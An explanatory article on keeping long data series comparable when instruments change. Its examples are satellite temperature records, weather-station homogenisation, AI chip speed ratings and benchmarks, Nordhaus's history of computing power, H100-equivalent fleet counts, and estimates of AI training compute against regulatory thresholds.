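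The local time of a satellite's readings also drifts. NOAA-15 crossed the equator at about 7:30 a.m. and p.m. in 1998 but at about 4:00 a.m. and p.m. in 2010, so its morning pass moved to before dawn and its evening pass moved into the warmer afternoon. This drift creates a false trend that depends on the shape of the daily temperature cycle, which varies by place and season. RSS adjusts every reading to what it would have been at local midnight, and until 2017 it took the shape of the cycle from a climate model.

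Finally, the satellites disagree even when they measure at the same time. Each carries a warm target for calibration, and the errors partly follow the target's temperature. Mears and Wentz write the reading of satellite i as

measured = true + Aᵢ + aᵢ × target temperatureᵢ + noise,

where Aᵢ is a fixed offset and aᵢ shows how strongly the target affects the reading. They estimate these numbers for all the satellites together from the months in which two or more were flying.

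NOAA-9 overlapped only briefly with its neighbours, and its target temperature barely changed during that time. The equations therefore fitted noise, and the best fit gave an implausibly large aᵢ. RSS added a term that pulls poorly determined values towards zero. The strength of the pull is a matter of judgement, and it affects the long-term trend.

### The sign error of 2005 and the revision of 2017

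In 2005, Mears and Wentz found that UAH had applied its time-of-day correction in the wrong direction. A correction with the wrong sign doubles the error it should remove. After UAH fixed this, the RSS trend was still more than 50% larger, at 0.19 °C per decade against 0.12 °C for UAH, according to *Discrepancies between surface and lower troposphere temperature trends resolved*, a summary by the Swiss Academy of Sciences (SCNAT).

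RSS later found a fault in its own correction. Satellites that passed over the same land at different hours still disagreed after the adjustment, so the model's daily cycle had to be wrong. For version 4 of its record, RSS altered the cycle until these disagreements were as small as possible. Mears and Wentz tested the method with three different models as the starting point. For the newer satellites, the warming over land from 1999 to 2016 was:

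| Model of the daily cycle | Unaltered (K per decade) | Fitted to the satellites (K per decade) |
|---|---|---|
| CCM3 | 0.079 | 0.164 |
| HadGEM1 | 0.299 | 0.157 |
| MERRA | 0.340 | 0.160 |

The unaltered models gave trends that differed by a factor of four, while the fitted versions almost agreed. Over the ocean, where temperature changes little between day and night, the choice of model made hardly any difference.

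The revision raised RSS's global trend for 1979 to 2016 from 0.134 to 0.174 K per decade, or about 30%. Carbon Brief's *Major correction to satellite data shows 140% faster warming since 1998* reports that the new trend since 1998 was 2.4 times the old one. The biggest changes fell in 2000–2007 and after 2012, so they had a large effect on any trend that started in 1998 but little effect on the first half of the record.

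UAH made its own revision, version 6, and the two records now agree fairly well up to about 1998. After that, RSS shows faster warming. The teams measure slightly different layers, but Spencer, writing for the UAH team in *Comments on the New RSS Lower Tropospheric Temperature Dataset* (2017), estimates that this accounts for 0.01 °C per decade or less of the difference. He names the time-of-day corrections as one source of the difference.

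Weather balloons have not settled the dispute. Remote Sensing Systems' *FAQ about the V4.0 TLT Update* (2017) reports that balloon records generally fit RSS better than UAH for about 1998 to 2007. But Mears and Wentz plot one balloon record over a longer period, and it shows warming of 0.190 K per decade, about halfway between RSS (0.238) and UAH (0.145) at the same locations. Balloon instruments have changed too, and Mears and Wentz warn that long-term balloon trends may be at least as uncertain as satellite trends.

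The two records still show different trends. *UAH v6.1 Global Temperature Update for May, 2026* (Spencer, 2026) gives a UAH trend of 0.16 °C per decade since January 1979. *State of the climate* (Hausfather, 2026) finds that RSS shows warming at close to the rate of surface records, which it puts at around 0.2 °C per decade since the 1970s. UAH and a third record, from the US agency NOAA, show considerably slower warming in recent years.

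### Correcting weather stations without an overlap

Weather stations move, and their thermometers and observing hours change, often with no period of parallel measurement. Venema, Mestre and colleagues (2012) report in *Benchmarking homogenization algorithms for monthly data* that long Western temperature records have a detectable break about every 15 to 20 years. Many of these breaks are as large as the climate change of the twentieth century.

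Climatologists find breaks in a station's temperature record by comparing it with those of nearby stations. Suppose a station is on average 0.3 °C warmer than its neighbours until 1960 and 0.5 °C cooler afterwards. Regional weather and warming affect all the stations and mostly cancel out of the difference, so the 0.8 °C shift probably comes from a change at that station. Subtracting 0.8 °C from its earlier readings puts the whole series on the later scale. The neighbours' records have breaks too, so the better methods compare many stations and allow for breaks in all of them.

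Nobody knows the true history of a real station, so Venema and colleagues tested the methods on artificial data. Venema alone generated century-long records for networks of 5, 9 or 15 stations, imitating real European climates. He added random breaks, missing months, local trends and a trend across the whole network. The other participants submitted 25 corrected versions before they learned where the breaks were.

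Most methods improved the temperature series, but only the best improved the rainfall series. Automatic methods could do as well as manual ones, and training in the software mattered a great deal. The number of breaks a method found was a poor measure of its quality, so the test also scored the errors left in the corrected values and trends, which matter more to users of the record.

The neighbour method is weakest when many stations change at once, for example when a national service replaces all its thermometers, because the break then cancels out of the differences between stations too. In *Homogenization of monthly series of temperature and precipitation*, Guijarro, López and colleagues repeated each test on 100 artificial samples. A package called ACMANT had the smallest errors overall, but others did better when most or all of the stations shifted in the same direction at the same time.

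### Short overlaps, drifting instruments and independent teams

An overlap can be too short to reveal a calibration error, or conditions can vary too little during it. NOAA-14's target temperature changed little while it overlapped with older satellites, but fluctuated much more after 1999, when NOAA-14 was the last of its type in operation. An error in its calibration was therefore almost undetectable during the overlap but could become large afterwards. RSS had to include the newer type of satellite in the calculation to determine the calibration value.

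With only two instruments, an analyst can detect a drift but not tell which one drifted. Readings from NOAA-14 and NOAA-15 drifted apart between 1999 and 2003, and RSS could not tell which satellite's were wrong. Dropping NOAA-14's data from that period lowers the long-term trend by 0.008 K per decade, and dropping NOAA-15's raises it by 0.007 K per decade. RSS kept both and counted the difference as uncertainty. When three or more satellites were flying, RSS could look for one that disagreed with the others, and it discarded several years of readings from the satellite Aqua for this reason. The solar record had only two instruments in the gap, so both sides turned to magnetic measurements and models.

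A team's error estimate can miss the effect of its choices. Willson and Mordvinov put the uncertainty of their solar trend at 0.001% per decade from comparing the instruments and less than 0.005% from sensor wear. Their estimate did not include the choice of bridge, and PMOD's trend differs from theirs by several times that much. A second team with a different method can expose this kind of uncertainty and can also find mistakes, as RSS did with UAH's reversed correction.

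Teams that use the same raw readings can share an error. Mears and Wentz compared two versions of each team's satellite record with balloon data. All four versions warmed relative to the balloon data in the early to mid-1990s, then cooled relative to it from 1999 to about 2006. The cause is unknown and could lie in the satellites, the balloons or both.

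## Comparing hardware speed across chips and number formats

Satellite teams at least start from readings. The speed on an AI chip's data sheet is usually a calculation, in which the manufacturer multiplies the number of arithmetic units by the operations each can do per clock tick and by the clock rate. Nvidia's V100 chip, from 2017, has 640 matrix units. Each can do 64 multiplications and 64 additions per tick, at up to 1.53 billion ticks a second, so the rated peak is

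640 × 128 × 1.53 billion ≈ 125 trillion operations a second,

or 125 teraFLOP/s (TFLOP/s). A program would reach this speed only if it kept every unit busy at every tick.

A chip's speed rating applies to one number format. The V100 is rated at 125 TFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 15.7 for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Since 2020, Nvidia has also published a doubled figure for *sparse* matrices. If two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, the chip can skip them and halve the computing time, but a *dense* matrix, which lacks this pattern, gets no benefit. The data sheet for the H100 (2022) lists 1,979 TFLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic, with a footnote identifying this as the sparse figure. The dense figure is 989. Comparing 1,979 with the V100's 125 gives a 16-fold gain, but the like-for-like gain is 8-fold. The H100's dense 8-bit rating is also 1,979, so the two are easy to confuse.

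### Breaks between number formats

A chip stores a floating-point number as a sign, an exponent that sets its size and a fraction that sets its precision. Numbers with fewer bits need smaller circuits and less data traffic, so the same chip can process more of them per second, but they are much less precise. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible bit patterns, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number. In Nvidia's 4-bit format, the only positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and each small block of numbers shares a scaling factor that multiplies these values.

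Nvidia's data sheets give these dense floating-point speeds, in TFLOP/s:

| Chip | Year | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 15.7 | 125 | – | – |
| A100 | 2020 | 19.5 | 312 | – | – |
| H100 | 2022 | 67 | 989 | 1,979 | – |
| B200 | 2024 | 75 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 |

From the V100 to the B200, speed grew 4.8-fold in 32-bit arithmetic, 18-fold in 16-bit, and 72-fold in each chip's fastest format. The chips came out just under seven years apart, so speed doubled about every 20 months in 16-bit arithmetic and every 13 months in each chip's fastest format.

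The difference between 18 and 72 comes from two doublings, one when the H100 added 8-bit floating-point arithmetic and one when the B200 added 4-bit. Both are breaks in the series, but they are hard to see on a chart because they coincided with new chip generations and make the line look steeper instead of broken.

The date of a break can also depend on what counts as an operation. The A100 can do 624 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second, so counting integer operations moves the first doubling from 2022 to 2020. Format names can also be misleading. Nvidia introduced TF32 with the A100 as a faster substitute for 32-bit arithmetic in AI work, but TF32 keeps only 19 bits. Including its speed of 156 TFLOP/s in a "32-bit" series would make the series jump tenfold in one generation.

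The 18-fold figure shows how much faster a B200 could run a program that stays in 16-bit arithmetic. The 72-fold figure applies to a developer who adopts every new format without losing accuracy, which has to be tested on the model. Neither figure describes the history of AI training well, because developers adopt new formats late. Many kept training in 16-bit on the H100, and DeepSeek's V3 was an early example, in December 2024, of a very large model trained mostly in 8-bit.

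What counts as "one chip" also changes between generations. The B200 combines two pieces of silicon and draws up to 1,000 watts, compared with 300 for the V100. Its 16-bit speed per watt is 5.4 times the V100's, a smaller gain than in speed per chip.

### Rated peak and measured speed

*The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* describes rated speed as a theoretical ceiling, far above the speed chips achieve. A common reason for the gap is that chips wait for data from memory. Suppose an H100 runs a language model with 30 billion 16-bit weights for a single user. To produce one token (a word or part of a word), it does about 60 billion operations and reads 60 gigabytes of weights. The arithmetic takes 0.06 milliseconds at the rated speed, but the reading takes 18 milliseconds at the chip's memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second. The arithmetic units are therefore idle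 more than 99% of the time. Serving many users together reduces the idle time because each read of the weights serves all of them, but it takes about 300 users for the arithmetic to take as long as the reading.

According to an older Epoch AI hardware study (cached by Longterm Wiki), compute per chip doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth doubled about every four years. At those rates, the ratio of arithmetic to memory doubles about every five and a half years, and rated speed becomes a poorer guide to performance on any job limited by memory.

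The TOP500 list has ranked supercomputers by measured speed since 1993. In its test, Linpack, the machine solves n equations in n unknowns using 64-bit arithmetic, and

speed = (⅔n³ + 2n²) / time.

Operators choose the problem size n, so they can give bigger machines bigger problems. Scores cannot saturate because the test has no maximum, which has helped the list keep using the same test for over thirty years. The drawback is that the test measures 64-bit arithmetic, which AI work hardly uses.

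A companion test, HPL-MxP, solves the same kind of problem in mixed precision. The machine first does the expensive part, which takes about ⅔n³ operations, in a short format. It then calculates the remaining error in 64-bit, corrects the solution and repeats until the answer is as accurate as Linpack's. Each correction takes only about n² operations, so nearly all the work runs at the faster speed. The TOP500 project also publishes results for HPCG, a test with mostly empty matrices in which memory speed matters far more. In June 2025, its lists gave these figures for El Capitan in the United States and Fugaku in Japan, in thousands of TFLOP/s:

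| Measure | El Capitan | Fugaku | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 64-bit peak | 2,746 | 537 | 5.1 |
| Linpack | 1,742 | 442 | 3.9 |
| HPL-MxP | 16,700 | 2,000 | 8.4 |
| HPCG | 17.4 | 16.0 | 1.1 |

El Capitan is from 1.1 to 8.4 times as fast as Fugaku, depending on the test. A factor estimated from one test would be badly wrong for another, even though all four rows are in the same unit.

MLPerf, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, comes closer to AI work. Its training tests measure how long a system takes to train a given model to a given quality. Entrants can use a short number format if the model still reaches the target, so the test deals with the format problem directly. But the tests keep changing. In 2025 Llama 3.1 405B replaced GPT-3 as the largest language-model test, and Digital Applied (2026) reports that the June 2026 round added a model with 671 billion parameters. *AI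 Hardware Benchmarks That Beat Peak FLOPS* (Hart, 2026) reports that the September round of the separate inference tests, which measure finished models in use, added agentic tasks and document retrieval. To compare systems across rounds, an analyst needs either a test that both rounds include or machines that ran both the old test and the new one.

Even on one machine, inference speed depends on how many requests run at once. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 from MLPerf Endpoints, a test that MLCommons published in November 2026. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system produced 48,929 tokens a second, or 32 per user, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. With five requests, it produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 per user. A series that mixes the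 two settings could show a 61-fold gain or loss in total throughput with no change of hardware.

Software changes also affect measured speed. The same article reports an eight-hour test by the companies WEKA and Nebius in which one eight-chip machine produced 3.7 times as many tokens per chip-hour after they added a shared storage layer, which saved it from repeating earlier work. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* argues that static benchmarks quickly become obsolete because software keeps improving, and that entrants often submit software built for the benchmark itself. An old chip's launch-day score therefore understates what it can do now, so testers have to rerun the chip with current software to isolate the hardware gain.

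### Joining the SPEC processor suites

General-purpose processors have a longer record of measured speed. SPEC, which publishes the standard tests, has released seven suites since 1989, most recently CPU 2026. The first contained 10 programs, and the 2017 suite contained 43, with more than seven million lines of source code, according to SPEC's history of its work. The score for each program is the running time on a reference machine divided by the running time on the tested machine, and the overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios. The first reference machine was the VAX-11/780, a minicomputer from the 1970s.

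One reason to replace a suite is that compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, may become able to skip work the suite is meant to measure. *How Many VAXes Fit in the Palms of Your Hands* points out that several of the original programs read no input. With all the data available in advance, a compiler could in theory work out the answer before the program runs and leave only a command to print it.

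The CPU DB project at Stanford University put 790 processors spanning 40 years on one scale. Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues report in *CPU DB* that they converted older scores to the 2006 scale with ratio splices, each estimated from machines that had scores on both suites. They also published the raw scores so that others could improve on the method. *The SPEC Benchmarks* gives formulas for each conversion step from 1989 to 2006 and for converting scores from two older tests, Dhrystone and Whetstone.

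Converting a score from the 1989 suite to the 2006 suite one step at a time takes four factors, and their errors build up. Most machines with scores on two successive suites were on sale around the changeover, so the last factor comes from computers of the mid-2000s and may not hold for a processor from 1990. Later suites use more memory, so the factor probably overstates how well older machines would do on them. The 2006 suite needs about a gigabyte of memory, and a typical PC with Intel's 386 processor (1985) had a few megabytes, so the 386 can be given a "SPEC 2006 equivalent" score even though it could not have run the test.

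Errors in the chain also affect conclusions drawn from it. Danowitz and colleagues put the gain from better design and software at about a hundredfold since the 386. They divided the total gain by the gain from faster transistors, which they estimated from published circuit delays, so any error in the total carries over proportionally. If the chain makes recent processors look 20% too fast relative to the 386, the true gain from design and software is about 83-fold.

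### Nordhaus's history of computing speed

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) presents a much longer series, covering 253 devices from pencil-and-paper arithmetic to the computers of 2006. Nordhaus sets manual calculation at 1, roughly the speed of someone who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80. On this scale, computing power grew about two-trillion-fold between 1850 and 2006.

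No task runs through the whole period, so the series changes instrument several times:

| Period | Main measure |
|---|---|
| Up to about 1944 | Time to add two numbers |
| 1944 to the 1970s | Instructions per second, and Kenneth Knight's formula |
| 1980s | Instructions per second, and the Dhrystone test |
| 1993 onwards | SPEC suites |

The formulas bridge the eras by combining specifications that are available for both old and new machines. One, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, is

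power = (6 + log₂ memory + word length / 2) / ((7 × add time + multiply time) / 8).

The numerator of Moravec's formula estimates how much information an operation handles, and the denominator is an average operation time that weights addition seven times as heavily as multiplication. For manual arithmetic, where an addition takes 7 seconds and a multiplication takes 80, the denominator is (7 × 7 + 80) / 8, or about 16 seconds. The formula's inputs are available for almost every computer since 1940, and Nordhaus could estimate them for many earlier devices. If a machine could not multiply, he assumed it used repeated addition. Knight's formula also includes input and output time, and he calibrated it against the performance of real machines.

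The VAX-11/780 links the later measures. By convention it is rated at one million instructions per second, and Nordhaus puts it at about 150 million times the speed of manual calculation. He treats the modern benchmarks as "essentially scalar multiples of one another", an assumption that any splice by ratio relies on.

Nordhaus warns of large errors before 1945, when estimates for the same machine can differ by a factor of three. Over the full 156 years, an error of that size changes the average growth rate of 18 percent a year by only 0.7 percentage points. But computing power in 1900–1939 was 2.7 times its late nineteenth-century level, so the same error could cancel that entire gain.

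The main finding is that progress sped up sharply around the Second World War. The best-fitting date for the change is 1944, which is also when the series switches from addition times to other measures. An error in joining the measures could have produced a jump in 1944, but not the decades of rapid growth that followed. Median clock speed, which needs no conversion between tests, also rose from less than one cycle a second in 1900–1939 to 25,000 in the 1940s. The acceleration is therefore real, although Nordhaus finds that the data cannot clearly distinguish 1944 from neighbouring years as the date of the change.

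A second acceleration, which he dates to 1985, is less certain. The typical machine's power only doubled between the 1970s and the 1980s, then rose 268-fold in the 1990s, and the benchmarks changed twice in between. Median memory fell by half from the 1970s to the 1980s, when cheap personal computers were spreading, so the kinds of machine in the sample probably changed as well. Clock speeds also rose slowly for a decade and then quickly, but a change in the sample would affect them too.

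*Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset*, by the research group AI Impacts, uses an earlier version of Nordhaus's study and warns that the figures appear to differ from other sources by orders of magnitude. Yet the group's *Trends in the cost of computing* finds that growth since the 1940s is fairly consistent across studies, if one of Nordhaus's units roughly equals an instruction. As in the solar record, a large error in the level need not change the growth rate.

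### H100 equivalents

To add up fleets of different AI chips, analysts express each chip as a fraction or multiple of an H100. The formula in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* is

H100 equivalents = number of chips × rated 8-bit speed / 1,979 TFLOP/s.

An A100 counts as 624 / 1,979 = 0.315 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* converts an estimated 147,645 A100s from early 2022 to 46,554 H100 equivalents. The 90% range is 113,423 to 191,482 for the number of chips and 35,763 to 60,376 for the equivalents. The ratio between the two is 0.315 at both ends, so the range for the equivalents includes uncertainty about the number of chips but not about how much work each can do. The counts are uncertain because Epoch AI infers them from Nvidia's revenue and estimated prices.

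On this measure, the world's AI chips add up to more than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

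The conversion factor contributes to this growth. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, rose about 65% to 800,000 in one quarter of 2026. Measured in H100 equivalents, shipments doubled to 2 million because the average chip also counted for about 21% more than before.

The unit has also changed. *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) used 16-bit speeds, while Epoch's default is now 8-bit. The A100 and B200 keep the same value in H100s because all three chips are twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. But Google rates its TPU v4 at 275 trillion operations a second in both formats, so the change cuts its value from 0.28 H100s to 0.14. Joining a 2024 estimate to a 2026 one would therefore make Google's v4 capacity appear to halve. Another change of format would also distort the series,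 since a B200 counts as 2.3 H100s in 16-bit or 8-bit but as 4.5 if each chip runs in its fastest floating-point format.

A single factor also fails when something other than arithmetic limits the work, because the right ratio between two chips then depends on the job. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so a factor based on arithmetic speed counts it as one H100. Its memory bandwidth is 4.8 terabytes a second instead of 3.35, which makes it 1.4 times as fast on a job limited by reading from memory. It also has more memory, so it can serve more users at once, and Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* cites up to 1.9 times the H100's output on a 70-billion-parameter model.

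Networking also limits speed. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, models inference speed with four constraints: arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and the delay in sending data. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents an inference index, introduced by Epoch AI in November 2026, that adds memory and communication between chips to arithmetic speed. For agentic work, in which a model carries out long, multi-step tasks, Nexithon Technologies reports that the index rates Nvidia's GB300 as equal to about 25 H100s. The GB300's 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times the H100's. Linking the chips in groups of 72 instead of 8 accounts for a factor of about 1.9.

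These are modelled figures for particular workloads, so 25 would be a poor conversion factor for training. But the choice of measure does affect the trend. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that growth with a 2.6-fold rise in 8-bit compute. For the same chips over the same year, the doubling time is about 5.5 months for inference capacity and 8.7 months for 8-bit compute.

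Dean and Larsen, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), proposed using a combined measure to check whether AI companies are slowing down. Each company would log the chip type and hours of every job and convert the hours into a single unit, such as H100 equivalents. It would then publish its conversion ratios and the share of the total used to make AI more capable, and an outside auditor would check the result.

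The ratio used to convert between chips could greatly change the share of compute that a company appears to use for capabilities research. Suppose a company uses 1,000 GB300s for capabilities research and 10,000 H100s to serve customers. At 2.5 H100s per GB300, research takes 2,500 / 12,500 = 20% of compute. At 25, it takes 25,000 / 35,000 = 71%. The lower ratio suits work limited by arithmetic, but capabilities research also includes a lot of inference, for example when models generate attempts at tasks for their own training. A company that had to use the lower ratio could make its research share look smaller by moving that inference to GB300s. If companies also published their chip-hours by chip type and kind of work, outsiders could recalculate the shares with other ratios.

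## Keeping estimates of training compute comparable

Rated chip speeds also affect the long series on training compute, because one of the two usual ways to estimate a training run's compute starts from the chips. The other counts operations, based on the model and its data. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the group records the developer's own figure if there is one. Otherwise it counts operations if it can, and estimates from the chips if it can't.

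### Counting the operations

For most language models the count is

compute ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, with repeats counted each time.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight per token in a training step. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, and each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. In the backward pass, the system works out how to change the weights. This requires two calculations, one for the weights themselves and one for the signals passing between layers. Each takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds about 4.

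N and D usually come from the developer's paper. If the paper gives only the model's design, Epoch AI adds up the operations layer by layer. Its worked example is the original transformer from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the design behind today's language models. The layers need 3.1 × 10⁸ operations per token in the forward pass, and training ran for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens, so the total is

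3 × 3.1 × 10⁸ × 300,000 × 25,000 ≈ 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Using the model's 213 million parameters, the shortcut gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, over a third more, because nearly a third of those parameters are in lookup tables that need no arithmetic. In very large models, such tables hold a tiny share of the parameters. The shortcut also omits the computation needed to compare each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, this computation adds about 4% at the 8,192-token length used for most of its training, but about two-thirds at 131,072 tokens.

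### Starting from the chips

The hardware estimate is

compute = number of chips × time × rated peak speed × utilisation,

where *utilisation* is the share of the rated peak that the training run achieves. Chips lose time waiting for memory and for one another, and Epoch AI puts the typical figure for large runs at 30 to 50%.

Developers often publish only some of these inputs. OpenAI said that iGPT-L, one version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took about 2,500 V100-days. Epoch AI assumes 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation, which gives

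2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

If OpenAI had used ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the chip's peak speed would be 15.7 TFLOP/s and the compute estimate would be about eight times lower. When a paper doesn't name the chip, Epoch AI may have to guess it from the institution and the year.

A developer's own figure can also need correcting. *Attention Is All You Need* reports 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for its larger model, which is 3.3 times Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count. The paper multiplies the training time (eight P100 chips for 3.5 days) by 9.5 TFLOP/s per chip, which is close to the chip's full rated speed. Using 30% of 9.5 TFLOP/s instead gives 6.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, in agreement with Epoch AI's count.

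### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

Models with published figures for both methods form an overlap. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the operation count is

6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² = 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Meta also reported 30.84 million H100-hours. At the dense 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s, those chips could have done

30.84 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² = 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Dividing the first figure by the second gives an implied utilisation of 34.5%. Meta reported 38 to 43%, depending on the stage of training. Interruptions, which Meta says took less than 10% of the time, explain some of the gap. The chip-hours may also include work outside the main run.

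Utilisation only makes sense relative to a particular peak. An analyst who combined the H100's 8-bit or sparse 16-bit peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s with a utilisation of 34.5% would estimate Llama 3.1's training compute at 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the correct figure. With a utilisation of 50%, the top of the typical range, the estimate would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would wrongly place the model above a 10²⁶ legal threshold.

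The same calculation works for other models whose developers published both sets of figures:

| Model | Operations (6 × N × D) | Chip-hours | Implied utilisation of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B (2023) | 5.5 × 10²³ | 1.02 million (A100) | 48% |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 8.4 × 10²³ | 1.72 million (A100) | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.0 million (H100) | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 30.84 million (H100) | 35% |
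| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.66 million (H800) | 35% |

The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same speed in these formats. DeepSeek trained V3 mostly in 8-bit and achieved only 17% of the H800's 8-bit peak. Applying the typical utilisation of 30 to 50% to that peak would have overestimated V3's compute by a factor of two to three.

The geometric mean of the five utilisations is 36%. Their natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.25, so the 95% range for another similar model extends a factor of about 2.1 above or below that mean. This uncertainty is tolerable for a series that grows several-fold a year.

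Utilisation may also be drifting over time, which is harder to deal with. The two models trained on A100s average 45%, and the three trained on newer chips average 31%. Assuming one figure throughout would make the later models look 1.46 times too large relative to the earlier ones. If the switch to newer chips came midway through a six-year record, a true growth rate of 5 times a year would appear as 5.5. Five models from two developers are too few to establish a drift, but they are enough to show that the assumed utilisation should come from runs of the same period, as Epoch AI's does when a developer hasn't reported the figure.

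### How Epoch AI records confidence

Epoch AI gives each entry one of three labels, each of which stands for a 90% interval:

| Label | Range either way | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | Developer reports everything, or only the utilisation is missing |
| Likely | 10 times | Several details are ambiguous |
| Speculative | 31 times | Chips and training time are rough guesses |

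MedBERT, a medical language model, took a week to train on a single V100 GPU. Its developers did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's matrix units, and these details could change the estimate of its training compute fourfold. The estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the chips and the length of the training run.

The label covers compute, parameters and dataset size together, and reflects whichever is least certain. A model with well-documented compute can therefore be labeled uncertain because nobody knows how much data it used. The labels' definition also changed in June 2024, when Epoch AI defined them as 90% intervals, according to its *Changelog*.

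A trend can be fairly precise even when the estimate for each model has a wide interval, provided that the errors are independent. Suppose 40 models are spread evenly over six years and every estimate is uncertain by a factor of 10 either way. If the true growth rate is 5 times a year, these errors alone would put the fitted rate between about 4.0 and 6.2 times a year in nine cases out of ten. Errors that all point the same way don't average out.

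### Changes in what analysts count

Some differences between estimates are close to a change of unit. Epoch AI counts a fused multiply-add as two operations, so it doubles any figure from a developer who counts it as one. It doesn't adjust for number format, so a 4-bit operation counts the same as a 32-bit one. For some older models, it records integer operations instead of floating-point ones.

Recomputed operations need a correction that varies from model to model. To save memory, a training system can discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the total by a third, from 6 to 8 operations per weight per token. For PaLM, a 2022 language model, Google reported a utilisation of 46.2% excluding the repeated work and 57.8% including it. A compute estimate based on chip-time is 25% higher with the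 second figure than with the first. The 6 × N × D formula excludes repeated work, so the lower figure matches it.

The formula has a different problem with *mixture-of-experts* models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, so N should be 37 billion. Using 671 billion would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high. It is also more than DeepSeek's chips could have done in the hours they ran, since even at their full 8-bit peak they could have done only 1.9 × 10²⁵. No single conversion factor would correct this error across a series, because the two parameter counts are equal for an ordinary dense model and their ratio varies among mixtures. A series based on total parameters would therefore have shown compute growing faster than it really did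 as developers moved from dense models to mixtures.

Other choices change what the estimate counts. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* defines training compute as the operations needed to train the final version of a system, which leaves out experiments and abandoned runs. Epoch AI includes pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) and any pretrained model used as a component, but records fine-tuning (further training of a pretrained model) in a separate column. It distinguishes fine-tuning from pretraining by how the developers describe the training, or by the clear use of a pretrained model in a distinct phase.

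That boundary matters more now that developers use a lot of compute for *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and is trained to favour what led to the better ones. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per weight, and training on it takes 6. If a developer generates ten tokens for every one it trains on, the total is 10 × 2 + 6 = 26 operations per weight for each token trained on, and counting only the training step leaves out more than three quarters of them. A hardware-based estimate would instead be too high if it used the utilisation from pretraining, because chips often sit idle during generation while they wait for memory.

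Leaving out reinforcement learning would have little effect on the trend if it always took the same share of training compute. But if its share grew from almost nothing to half the total within two years, a series that counts only pretraining would understate annual growth over that period by a factor of √2, showing 3.5 times a year instead of 5.

*Synthetic data* is training text that another model wrote. In *distillation*, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Take a student with 8 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens, one trillion of them written by Llama 3.1 405B:

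| What the count includes | FLOP | Relative size |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1 |
| … and generating the synthetic tokens | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 |
| … and training the teacher | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 55 |

Each row is a useful measure. The first row gives the compute needed by someone who already has the data, and the last gives the compute needed to produce the student from scratch. No fixed factor converts one to the other, because the ratio depends on the sizes of both models and on how much data the teacher generated. If several students share one teacher, adding up their last-row totals would also count the teacher's training once for each student.

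### How the law tells developers to count

In the European Union, a developer's duties depend on how much compute it used to train a model. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The AI Act's presumption of systemic risk begins at 10²⁵ FLOP.

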